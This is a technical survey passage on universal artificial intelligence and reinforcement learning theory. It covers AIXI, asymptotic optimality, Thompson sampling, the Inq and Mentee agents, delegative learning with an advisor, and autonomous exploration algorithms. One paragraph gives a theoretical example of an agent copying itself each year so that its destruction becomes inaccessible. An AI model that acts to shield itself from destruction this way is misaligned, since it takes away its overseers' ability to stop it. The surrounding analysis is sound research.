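Theorists still use AIXI as an upper bound on intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, place AI systems on a continuum of Legg-Hutter intelligence that runs from human-level AI, through systems that outperform large groups of experts, to AIXI. Systems can get closer and closer to AIXI but never reach it, because no computer can run it. A specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but according to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI must outperform it once the set of tasks is broad enough.

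They are more cautious than Legg and Hutter were about the choice of universal computer. They write that researchers often consider this choice irrelevant, but that it may matter in practice. They also concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI systems that have to be useful in ours. One could count only tasks of human interest, but strictly limiting the measure to them would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

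Another weakness is that AIXI isn't part of any environment it considers. It considers only computable worlds, so it can't consider one that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) try to turn the usual complaints about this into exact statements and proofs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) extend the theory to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations.

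Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that these agents could set a gold standard for learning among many agents. The main guarantees they give concern prediction and stable behaviour in groups, and don't show that an agent will solve every problem it could.

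In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) abandons reward as the basis of intelligent behaviour. His agent considers every program that could generate a complete history, including the actions. When its turn comes, it predicts what the world would have produced in its place and outputs that. A hidden coin toss determines each time whether the answer is produced by the world or by the agent, so the agent can't behave differently when it is only watching.

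Suppose the agent is given the name of a door each time, and a fixed rule determines the right code. If the world's program has a weight of 2^(−40) and the coin is fair, Ortega's theorem implies that the agent makes fewer than 28 mistakes on average over its infinite life. If every door keeps coming up, the agent eventually opens all of them, as the criterion requires. Ortega doesn't claim that the agent earns the most reward possible. The agent can learn the rule only because it is repeatedly shown correct codes.

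## Guarantees in every computable environment, and the problem of irreversible mistakes

An agent that isn't shown the right answers has to find them by trying, and some tries can't be undone. Suppose the agent starts in a hall with two identical doors. One leads to the rest of the building, which contains every problem the agent could solve. The other leads to an empty room. Whichever door the agent goes through locks permanently behind it. Legg (2008) describes this world in *Machine Super Intelligence* with rewards instead of problems, so that one door leads to heaven and the other to hell. He credits the example to Hutter.

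The world comes in two versions, with the building on the left or on the right, and the agent can't tell which one it is in from anything in the hall, however long it waits. It therefore behaves the same way in both until it has chosen. If it goes left with probability q, it gets into the building with probability q in one version and at most 1 − q in the other, and these can't both be more than one half. Tossing a coin gives one half in both versions, and no agent has a better worst case.

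So no agent can be certain of meeting the universal problem-solving criterion in both versions. A prior doesn't change this, because an agent that starts out 90 percent sure of the left door will always take it, and will therefore always fail in the version with the building on the right.

The problems in the building are achievable but not findable, like opening a safe that allows only one try. Under a criterion that counts only findable problems, the agent is therefore not penalized for failing them, but only because the criterion excludes every problem in the building.

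### Comparing the agent with what is still possible

One response to traps like the empty room is to ask for less. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare an agent with the best that any agent could still do from the same position. Let V(π, h) be the discounted future reward that policy π can expect after history h, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let V*(h) be the highest value any policy has after the same history. The gap between them is V*(h) − V(π, h). For a given class of environments, a policy is

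- *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero over time in every environment in the class;
- *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over the agent's life so far shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.

If chance is involved, this has to happen with probability 1.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of an agent that is weakly but not strongly optimal. One lever always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. The agent pulls the bad lever in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good one otherwise. Its mistakes become so rare, with only 20 in the first million cycles, that its average gap shrinks to zero. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, each mistake opens a gap of at least 0.05, and the mistakes never end, so the gap itself never settles at zero.

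Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least when the discount function is computable. Their proof depends on when an agent may stop exploring. Suppose a green button gives a reward of 0.5 and a red button gives none. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, an agent loses a fixed part of its value each time it presses red six times in a row, so a strongly optimal agent can do this only finitely often. After some cycle T, it never does so again.

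Another environment is identical up to cycle T. After that, six presses of red in a row unlock a bonus, and the sixth press and all later presses of red pay 1. The agent sees no difference, so it never presses red six times in a row and never gets more than 0.5 per cycle. Always pressing red would be worth 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The gap therefore stays above 0.25 forever, so the agent isn't strongly optimal after all.

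Weak optimality is possible if the agent discounts geometrically, by the same factor γ in every cycle. Lattimore and Hutter's policy goes through a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. In cycle n it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n cycles, which is about 14 cycles when n is one million. The bursts get longer but take up a shrinking share of the agent's time.

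No computer can run this policy exactly, because no program can always identify the first environment that fits. Lattimore and Hutter also show that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal, because a computable environment can predict each of the program's actions and reward only the alternative to it.

An agent that looks too far ahead can't be weakly optimal either. Suppose an agent of age t always gives half its weight to the next t cycles. Pressing red now gives a reward of 0.25 instead of 0, and the bonus may require the agent to press red for as many cycles as it has already lived. Unlocking the bonus would be worth the wait. But an agent that keeps checking for it must press red for a fixed share of its life, and if there is no bonus, its average gap doesn't shrink to zero.

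### Agents that explore at random

The proof against strong optimality needs a cycle T after which the agent stops exploring. An agent that explores at random may have no such cycle. Suppose it presses red in cycle t with probability t^(−1/6). In cycle one million, that probability is one in ten, and the chance of six presses in a row is about one in a million. In general, the chance that a run of six starts in cycle t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the runs keep happening forever, even though the probability of pressing red shrinks to zero.

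This schedule works for the two buttons but not in every environment. If the bonus is available only in cycles 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent may miss it every time. A general agent needs a better way to decide when to explore.

*Thompson sampling* is one such method. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts optimally for that environment for a while, updates its probabilities and draws again. In the room where AIXI keeps pressing the green button instead of looking for the door's two-digit code, a Thompson sampler draws a world where the code is, say, 37. It types 37, and if the door stays shut, it rules that world out. It therefore opens the door after at most 100 draws.

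Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal *in mean* in all computable environments, including random ones, so the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it, or others where much the same behaviour is best. Environments in which the agent expects too much reward lose their probability once it acts on that expectation. The result holds even for very far-sighted agents. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly optimal, since neither property implies the other.

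They did show that it isn't strongly optimal. In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.5 per cycle or make an unrewarded two-step trip to a place that may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown future date. However many trips fail, that date may still lie ahead, so the agent keeps setting out. Halfway there, it would do better to turn back, but it has committed to acting on the environment it sampled. With γ = 0.95, its value falls about 0.024 short of the optimum each time.

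Meeting the guarantee can also mean giving up a lot of reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, an agent that settles for the reliable lever gets about 10 less than it would from always pulling the best one. A Thompson sampler gets about 500 less on average because it spends pulls searching for the best lever.

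Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, finally found a strongly optimal agent, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. Inq weights all computable environments by simplicity. For every length m, it works out which "expedition" of m cycles would teach it the most, measured by how much it expects its probabilities to change. In each cycle, it may take the next step of one of these expeditions, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Otherwise it takes the action it expects to be best for reward.

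Unlike a Thompson sampler, Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. It completes a six-cycle expedition only if it randomly chooses that expedition six times in a row. This keeps Inq's value from dropping whenever it starts one. Inq's prior also leaves it only a finite amount to learn. As this runs out, the probability of exploring shrinks to zero, and Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action, including those it rarely takes.

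| Source | Kind of agent | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic | Strong optimality is impossible | Computable discounting |
| Lattimore and Hutter | Random bursts of exploration | Weakly optimal | Deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| Leike and colleagues | Thompson sampling | Optimal in mean | None on discounting |
| Cohen and colleagues | Inq | Strongly optimal | The agent doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages |

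The results are compatible because the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies, and Inq acts partly at random. Inq's discounting also means it is not one of the far-sighted agents for which even weak optimality can fail. Like the other two agents in the table that succeed, it is an ideal that no computer can run exactly.

### An optimal agent in a trap

In the two-door world, an agent that enters the empty room becomes optimal at once. No agent can ever get any reward there, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this consequence of their definition and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

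The criterion is stricter on this point, because it counts every problem that was solvable at the start. A similar standard for reward is *regret*, which is how much less total reward an agent expects to collect than the best policy for that environment would have collected from the beginning. If the building gives a reward of 1 per cycle, an agent in the empty room has missed a million in reward after a million cycles. An agent that chooses a door by tossing a coin has a regret of half a million in either version, and no agent can guarantee a lower regret in both versions.

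In other respects asymptotic optimality requires more than the criterion. Under the criterion, an agent that opens a door once has solved the problem of opening it. An asymptotically optimal agent must keep using the door for as long as doing so is worthwhile, but it can ignore any door once it has learned that nothing valuable is behind it.

Exploration is dangerous. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore even the traps, "because they might contain hidden treasure".

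### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this remark into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They call an event *accessible infinitely often* if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which a fixed number of steps would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event *becomes inaccessible*. They proved that a strongly optimal agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible, with probability 1.

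The event that matters most is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately don't settle on a definition, but it could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent *incapacitated*. They argue that a person who has no way to harm themselves has lost most ordinary abilities, and mention that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

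The theorem depends on a *No Heaven Assumption*, which is that the agent cannot keep its reward close to the maximum forever in the true environment. It may still get the maximum reward now and then, even infinitely often.

Suppose an agent often walks past a ledge, and each jump from it has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent. A strongly optimal agent can't jump 50 times and then stop for good. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st jump and then gives the maximum reward forever, and the agent's history fits both equally well. The agent must eventually do nearly as well as possible in that environment too, where the best action is to jump, and it can't do so if it never jumps again. The same argument applies to any other number of jumps.

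Under the *Try Everything Lemma*, a strongly optimal agent carries out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. The No Heaven Assumption is necessary because an agent that already gets nearly the maximum reward has nothing to gain from another jump. The agent in the example keeps jumping, and after 1,000 jumps it has about one chance in 23,000 of still being there.

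This argument reverses the one about the dogmatic prior, in which an imaginary hell kept AIXI from trying anything new. Here an imaginary heaven makes the agent try everything. Almost the same result holds for weakly optimal agents, except that the dangerous situation has to take up a lasting share of the agent's time. Inq and Thompson sampling try everything even where a heaven exists. But AIXI may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable.

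The term "incapacitated" covers some agents that have not been weakened. Suppose an agent makes another backup of itself every year, so that destroying all the copies takes more and more steps. No fixed number of steps will always be enough, so its destruction becomes inaccessible, even though the agent is stronger than ever. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event may become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to real incapacity. But their conclusion is hard to dispute for an agent that stays about as fragile as it was.

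The same reasoning applies to the criterion. In some computable environment, a door opens only at the 51st jump. An agent that must open every achievable door has to make that jump, even though the same jump would be fatal in another environment.

In a safe environment, the exploration implied by the same lemma is useful. Suppose the environment is finite and communicating, and the agent can recognize its states. Some state keeps recurring, and from there the agent eventually carries out every plan, including a plan to reach each of the other states. A strongly optimal agent therefore solves every problem of the form "reach this state", at least if the No Heaven Assumption holds. An agent that wanders at random solves these problems too, but a strongly optimal agent also learns to get the available reward.

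### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. The mentor sometimes picks the next action; otherwise, Mentee takes the action it believes is best. The more Mentee expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control.

If Mentee doesn't look further and further ahead as it ages, its probability of handing control to the mentor approaches zero in the long run, because it has only a finite amount to learn about the environment and the mentor. Its value also becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, because by then it can accurately predict what acting like the mentor would earn and would detect if it were doing worse. Mentee can also outperform its mentor, which would not be expected of an agent that merely imitates.

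Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each square had a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into a trap. The mentor's knowledge made the test easier, since real mentors rarely know where all the traps are.

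The guarantee also has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It compares Mentee with what the mentor could do from Mentee's current position, so a Mentee in the empty room satisfies it. Mentee can end up there because it decides at random whether to hand over control, and may choose a door itself. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself while pursuing reward based on a mistaken belief. Mentee is also not guaranteed to ever open a door that the mentor never opens.

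They compare the mentor to parents who try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. Such parents change the environment as well as giving advice.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) compares two agents to define how forgiving an environment must be. One makes k arbitrary moves before learning how the environment works, while the other acts optimally from the start. The environment is *value-stable* if, after those k moves, the first agent can collect as much reward as the second, apart from a loss that becomes negligible relative to k as k grows. If the environment involves chance, this must hold with high probability.

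Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any list of value-stable environments, even an infinite one, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in all of them. Roughly, the policy assumes it is in the first environment on the list that fits its history and tries to earn as much reward as it can there. From time to time it tests whether it is in another environment where it could earn more, and it crosses out whichever one turns out to be wrong.

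Suppose the only lever that gives reward is at one end of an endless corridor. An agent that has walked k steps away needs k steps to get back, which is too slow for value-stability. If a lift can take it back in one step from anywhere, the environment is value-stable. A reset has the same effect as the lift, and it also solves the problem in the two-door world, because an agent in the empty room can return to the hall and take the other door.

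Without the lift, the corridor is only *recoverable*, meaning that mistakes never put the best average out of reach, but making up for them may take a long time. For any list of recoverable environments, there is still a single policy that gets as close as you like to the best average infinitely often in every one of them, though its average may fall again in between.

Ryabko and Hutter also show that they can't simply drop the speed requirement. In their example, pressing green gives a reward of 1, and pressing red gives nothing until the agent has pressed it more times in a row than it has pressed green in its whole life. After that, red may give 2. An agent can always make up for its earlier green presses by pressing red for long enough. But if red never gives 2, an agent that keeps testing it will repeatedly lower its average reward to one half or less. Value-stability isn't necessary,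 however, since some lists of environments without it still allow a single policy that achieves the best average reward in every one.

For environments with traps, they define a *worst-case value*, the average reward an agent can still attain after any finite sequence of mistakes. Under a similar condition on the speed of recovery, one policy achieves at least this value in every environment on the list. The theorem applies to the two-door world, but the worst-case value there is zero, the reward in the empty room.

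### Asking before acting

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) allows traps and still compares the agent with the best policy followed from the beginning. The work belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme for developing a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Kosoy objects that the usual guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Neither is acceptable for controlling a spaceship or performing surgery, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters.

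In Kosoy's set-up, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor, who acts on its behalf. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small fixed probability of choosing the action that is best in the long run. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. Its method combines Thompson sampling with a safety check:

1. It draws a hypothesis and looks up the best action according to that hypothesis.
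2. It takes the action only if, according to every hypothesis it still considers possible, the advisor might take that action too.
3. Otherwise it asks the advisor to act, and updates its probabilities using both the advisor's choice and the result.

In the two-door world, the agent has one hypothesis in which the advisor always goes left and another in which it always goes right. Neither door passes the check, so the agent asks, and the advisor leads it into the building. Mentee might have gone through a door without asking.

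Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the total possible reward, shrinks to zero as the agent looks further ahead. If 1 − γ becomes 10,000 times smaller, so that the agent looks about 10,000 times further ahead, the upper limit on this share becomes ten times smaller, and the number of times the agent asks for help grows only about tenfold. Always asking for help wouldn't achieve such low regret, because the advisor may choose at random among actions that are safe but far from equally good.

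The result covers only finite lists of hypotheses about environments with finitely many states and actions, and the regret bound gets looser as the list grows, so it falls far short of a guarantee for all computable environments. The designer must also know in advance how far ahead the agent will look. Some risk remains because the agent discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, and one of these could be true.

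The advisor provides information about the traps, which the agent in the hall could get only by falling into them. Kosoy argues that some such prior knowledge is unavoidable, and that for any task people can already do, somebody has it. For a problem that nobody has solved, there may be no advisor who knows which door is safe.

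## Learning to reach every state within a given distance

An agent that can always return to its starting point doesn't need an advisor, because none of its mistakes is final. For such agents, researchers have proved guarantees that include a limit on the number of steps. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) give the agent no rewards. Its only task is to find every state it can reliably reach within L steps of the start, learn a policy for reaching each one, and then stop. Lim and Auer judge the agent by how much exploration this takes.

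This task is called *autonomous exploration*. It was proposed partly because researchers had no agreed way to compare exploration algorithms, and the talk *Autonomous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) presents navigation skill as one possible measure.

### States the agent can control

The environment is a Markov decision process, the "MDP" of the title. At each step the agent sees its current state and picks one of A actions. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and that action. One action is a reset, which always returns the agent to the start.

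A state is *L-controllable* if some policy reaches it from the start in at most L steps on average. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, stress that this is stricter than being reachable. Suppose the agent starts in a lobby with a lift that goes to one of 1,000 floors at random. It could reach floor 612 in one ride, but on average it needs 1,000 rides, with a reset to the lobby after each of the 999 misses. If each ride and each reset is one step, floor 612 is L-controllable only if L is at least 1,999.

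Lim and Auer showed that finding all the L-controllable states can take a number of steps exponential in L or in the number of those states, because the best route to one may pass through states the agent can't control.

For example, suppose each of the 1,000 floors has two chutes. One leads to a garden and the other back to the lobby, and which is which differs from floor to floor. An agent that knows every floor gets from the lobby to the garden in two steps, so the garden is 2-controllable. A new agent that rides the lift and guesses a chute needs four steps on average. To get the average down to 2.2 steps, the agent has to know the right chute on about 820 floors, and since it can't choose where the lift stops, learning them takes about 1,700 rides.

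If the building had a billion floors, the garden would still be two steps away, but the agent would need well over a billion rides to learn the chutes. The same problem can arise without such a lift. If each step leads at random to one of two new rooms, the agent could be in any of about a billion rooms after 30 steps.

### Building outwards from the start

Lim and Auer therefore count only states that the agent can reach through other states it controls. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, give a way to construct this set:

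1. Let K₁ contain only the start.
2. Let K₂ contain every state that the agent can reach in at most L steps on average if it has to reset whenever it enters a state outside K₁ other than its goal.
3. Construct K₃ from K₂ in the same way, and so on, until the set stops growing.

The states in the final set are *incrementally L-controllable*. There are only finitely many of them, even if the environment is infinite.

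In a long corridor with L = 5, each round adds one room, and the set stops growing at the sixth room. In the building with the lift, the set never grows beyond the lobby. No floor is 5-controllable, so the agent has to reset as soon as the lift doors open and never tries a chute. If L is at least 1,999, all the floors enter the set together, and the garden enters in the next round.

The definition thus excludes some states close to the start to keep the search to a manageable size. That seems reasonable for a fixed L, though an agent that stopped at L = 5 would miss a garden it could have learned to reach in two steps.

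### One algorithm step by step

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Layered Autonomous Exploration (LAE), follows the same construction without knowing any of the probabilities. The designer chooses L, a margin of error ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ. The agent then does the following:

1. *Expand.* It travels to each state it already knows how to reach, tries every action there many times, and lists the new states it sees as candidates.
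2. *Propose.* It estimates how fast it could reach each candidate by way of known states only, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. The estimates are optimistic, so where the agent has little data, it assumes that a route is about as fast as the data allow.
3. *Test.* If the estimate is at most L, the agent tries the route repeatedly from the start. The number of trials grows roughly as 1/ε². If the average time exceeds the estimate by more than εL/2, the agent keeps the new data and goes back to step 2. Otherwise it puts the state on a waiting list and proposes another.
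4. *Add a layer.* When no remaining candidate has an estimate of L or less, the agent adds the waiting list to its known states and goes back to step 1. If the list is empty, it goes on to step 5.
5. *Consolidate.* It works out and tests a new route to each known state, this time using all the known states.

The agent can safely stop because its estimates are optimistic. They are very unlikely to be higher than the true times, so if the estimate for a candidate is above L, the agent can give up on it. A candidate that looks close only because data is missing will fail its test, and the test supplies some of the missing data.

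Step 5 matters because a state learned late can open a shortcut to one learned early. In an example adapted from Tarbouriech and colleagues, a route from the lobby leads to the kitchen after nine steps half the time and to the pantry after ten steps otherwise. The kitchen is one step from the pantry. Until the pantry is a known state, the agent has to reset whenever it ends up there, and it needs an average of 20 steps to reach the kitchen. Once it can continue from the pantry, it needs an average of ten.

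With probability at least 1 − δ, LAE finds every incrementally L-controllable state and adds only states that are incrementally controllable within L(1 + ε) steps.

### What the exploration costs

Lim and Auer's algorithm is called UcbExplore. Tarbouriech and colleagues later introduced DisCo, short for "Discover and Control". *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cai, Ma and Du, 2022) then introduced Value-Aware Autonomous Exploration (VALAE).

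The algorithms guarantee different limits on how long a route can be. Suppose L = 100 and ε = 0.1, and the best route to some state through the incrementally controllable states takes five steps. UcbExplore may return a route of up to L(1 + ε) steps, which is 110. DisCo and VALAE may exceed the best route by up to εL steps, which allows 15. LAE may take at most 1 + ε times as many steps as the best route, which allows 5.5.

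The table gives the leading term in the number of steps each algorithm needs, ignoring constants and logarithms. S_L is the number of incrementally L-controllable states, and S_2L and S are the corresponding numbers for distances 2L and L(1 + ε). Γ is the largest number of those S states that a single action in one of them can lead to.

| Algorithm | Leading term | Longest route allowed |
|---|---|---|
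| UcbExplore | L³SΓA/ε³ | L(1 + ε) |
| DisCo | L³SΓA/ε² | best + εL |
| VALAE | L S_2L A/ε² | best + εL |
| LAE | LSΓA/ε² | best × (1 + ε) |
| LAE, if the layers are clearly separated | L S_L A/ε² | best × (1 + ε) |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | L S_L A/ε² | L(1 + ε) |

These figures come from Chen and colleagues. Tarbouriech and colleagues give L⁵ for DisCo and L⁶ for UcbExplore, but they measure the error in steps instead of as a fraction of L, and converting the units reduces both exponents to 3. Even after this conversion, the papers disagree about UcbExplore. Tarbouriech and colleagues report its bound without the factor Γ, while Cai and colleagues list it with S² in place of SΓ.

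UcbExplore needs more steps by a factor of 1/ε because it lets each attempt run for a long time before resetting. With L = 10 and an error of a tenth of a step, it waits 1,010 steps. Tarbouriech and colleagues show that resetting after 308 steps would be enough to find good routes, and that the necessary wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. DisCo tries every action in every known state equally often, whereas VALAE and LAE collect much of their data while testing routes. More of their data therefore comes from the states on those routes, which helps reduce the factor of L³ to L.

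VALAE's bound looks better than LAE's because it lacks Γ, but it depends on S_2L because VALAE starts with a rough run of DisCo that may include states up to twice as far away as necessary. In a building shaped like a grid, doubling the distance gives about four times as many states. Chen and colleagues show that other environments can have exponentially more.

The leading terms can also understate the full bounds, because they dominate only when ε is very small. LAE's full bound includes the term L³S³A, which doesn't depend on ε. With L = 10, S = 100, A = 4, Γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 800,000 and L³S³A is 4 billion.

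*Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms* (2023) presents a more modular method that can use existing reinforcement learning algorithms as components.

### Why no algorithm can be much faster

Cai and colleagues proved the lower bound using an environment with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. Every ordinary action at the start leads to the middle with probability 2/L, so getting there takes L/2 steps on average. In the middle, one action leads to the goal with probability 2/L, and each of the others does so with a slightly lower probability, 2/((1 + 6ε)L).

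With L = 20 and ε = 0.1, the good action succeeds 10 percent of the time and the others 6.25 percent. An agent that takes the good action reaches the goal in 20 steps on average. With any other action it needs 26, more than the 22 allowed, so it has to find the good one. Telling these two small probabilities apart takes a number of tries proportional to L/ε², and the agent may have to do this for each of the A actions. To get the factor S_L, Cai and colleagues add more middle states and hide a single good action in one of them.

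LAE matches this bound if the layers are clearly separated, meaning that any state outside the next layer is more than L(1 + ε) steps away. Chen and colleagues left open whether an algorithm can match the bound without that condition.

### Experiments

Tarbouriech and colleagues compared DisCo with UcbExplore in an environment of 12 states: a start state, a chain of five states, and six "confusing" states. One action at the start leads to a random confusing state, and from there any action leads to the end of the chain. They set L to 4.5 and averaged over 50 runs. With an allowed error of 0.1 steps, DisCo needed 374,263 steps and UcbExplore needed 5,076,688. With an allowed error of 0.8 steps, DisCo needed 9,891 and UcbExplore needed 21,270.

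DisCo always found a route to the end of the chain that takes four steps on average. UcbExplore's routes averaged 4.94 steps when the allowed error was 0.4. A route through the confusing states takes only two steps, but neither algorithm can use it because the agent can't control which confusing state it lands in.

In a second environment, a "combination lock" with six states, DisCo took 30,117 steps and UcbExplore took 90,232, averaged over 20 runs. This ranking agrees with the theory, but both algorithms took many steps for such small environments. They would have taken even more if Tarbouriech and colleagues hadn't removed the constants and most of the logarithmic factors from both algorithms.

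After exploring with DisCo, the agent can reuse its data if some moves later carry larger penalties than others. It can find routes among the states it knows with nearly the lowest total penalty, without exploring again.

Tarbouriech and colleagues also compare DisCo to Go-Explore, an algorithm for video games in which rewards are rare. Go-Explore stores the states it has visited, returns to a promising one and explores from there. The first version of Go-Explore relied on a deterministic game that could restore earlier states, whereas DisCo learns how to return to them.

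### Letting the distance grow

For a fixed L, the agent stops after finitely many states. To turn this into a version of the universal problem-solving criterion, it can run LAE with L = 1, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, without end.

Every reachable state becomes incrementally L-controllable once L is large enough. Suppose a path to the state has n moves and visits no state twice, and let P be the probability that all n moves work. An agent that follows the path and resets whenever it strays needs at most (n + 1)/P steps on average to reach the state. The same limit holds for every state along the way, so an L of (n + 1)/P is enough, though a smaller one may also work.

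The agent can allow a failure probability of 0.5 percent in the first run, half that in the second, and so on, for a total of at most 1 percent. Then, with probability at least 99 percent, it eventually learns a reliable route to every reachable state. This guarantee requires no prior over environments, though the agent does infer how often a move will work from how often it has worked.

LAE can handle infinitely many states, which matters for open-ended agents. Lim and Auer claimed this for UcbExplore, but Tarbouriech and colleagues found a gap in the proof, which Lim and Auer acknowledged. DisCo and VALAE need to be given an upper limit on the total number of states in advance, because they divide the permitted risk of error among all the states that might turn up. LAE instead guesses how many states are within its range and doubles the guess when it finds more.

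If a state first counts as reachable at distance L, the agent learns to reach it in a run with a distance below 2L, and all the earlier runs together take at most about as many steps as that one. The bounds therefore limit the leading term of the total number of steps to about 4LS′ΓA/ε², where S′ and Γ now refer to the states within 2L(1 + ε) steps. The agent can't calculate this limit beforehand, because it doesn't know how many states there are.

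If one of its moves is a reset, an agent that moves at random also reaches every reachable state eventually, even in an infinite building, but it can take far longer. Suppose each of 20 rooms has four buttons, one of which leads to the next room while the other three lead back to the start. Pressing buttons at random takes about 1.5 trillion steps on average to get through all 20 rooms. An agent that knows that each button's effect never changes, and learns the rooms one at a time, in order, needs at most 840 steps.

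The order is reversed in the building with the lift. An agent that rides up and takes a random chute reaches the garden in four steps on average, while LAE doesn't try any chute until L reaches 2,048. When a problem only has to be solved once, acting randomly can take far fewer steps than learning to reach states reliably.

Mastering states one at a time also doesn't help when there are too many of them. If every string of digits typed on a keypad is a separate state, more than a trillion states are within 12 steps of the start. An agent that has to learn a route to each does at least as much work as one that tries every 12-digit code.

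### Problems that are not states

The guarantee depends on a reset that works in every state, so the environment can't contain traps. Cai and colleagues explain that the agent needs the reset even when nothing has gone wrong, because after reaching one goal it must return to the start to practise for the next. A reset also undoes earlier changes, so the agent can combine two results only within a single attempt.

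Each goal has to be a single state, which excludes some easy problems. "Get above floor 500" takes three steps on average with the random lift, since half of all rides succeed. But no individual floor is controllable at that distance, so LAE with L = 3 doesn't learn to reach this goal. Goals that depend on the past, such as "visit the kitchen and then the pantry", count only if the state includes a record of where the agent has been. Adding such information quickly increases the number of states. If the state has to include which of 30 doors are open, each room corresponds to more than a billion states.

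The agent must also be able to tell which state it is in, and the probabilities mustn't change. Tarbouriech and colleagues suggest combining DisCo with an existing method for environments that change.

Finally, the states have to be countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A robot arm's positions aren't countable, and the arm may have no chance of stopping at exactly a given point. A designer could divide the space into small regions and treat each as a state, but smaller regions mean more states to learn. Chen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous spaces for future work.

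## Learning rules that succeed whenever success is possible

Most of the guarantees so far depend on a helpful condition, such as a reset that always works or an advisor who avoids every trap. Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, asks what a learner can do if it assumes only that success is possible. He studies prediction instead of action. The learner sees items one at a time and guesses something about each, such as whether a door is locked, given its position and measurements. A wrong guess does no lasting damage, so traps can't cause the learner to fail.

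### Success without a rate

The older theory of prediction assumes that the items are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Let L* be the lowest error rate possible for someone who knows that distribution. L* is above zero if doors that look identical are sometimes locked and sometimes not. A learning rule is *universally consistent* if, for every distribution, its expected error rate approaches L* as the number of examples n grows.

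Stone's *Consistent Nonparametric Regression* (1977) showed that such rules exist. The result "stunned" researchers in the field, according to *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. One of Stone's rules finds the k earlier doors most similar to the new one and goes with the majority. It is universally consistent if, as the number of examples n grows, k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. With k = √n, for example, the rule uses 100 neighbours out of 10,000 examples and 1,000 out of a million.

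Suppose 80 percent of the doors of some type are locked. The best guess is always "locked", so L* is 20 percent for these doors. A rule that copies the nearest neighbour is wrong whenever the two doors differ, which happens 32 percent of the time. Most of the 101 nearest neighbours will almost always be locked, so a rule that follows the majority has an error rate close to 20 percent. But k must stay a small share of n, or the vote will include doors that are quite unlike the new one.

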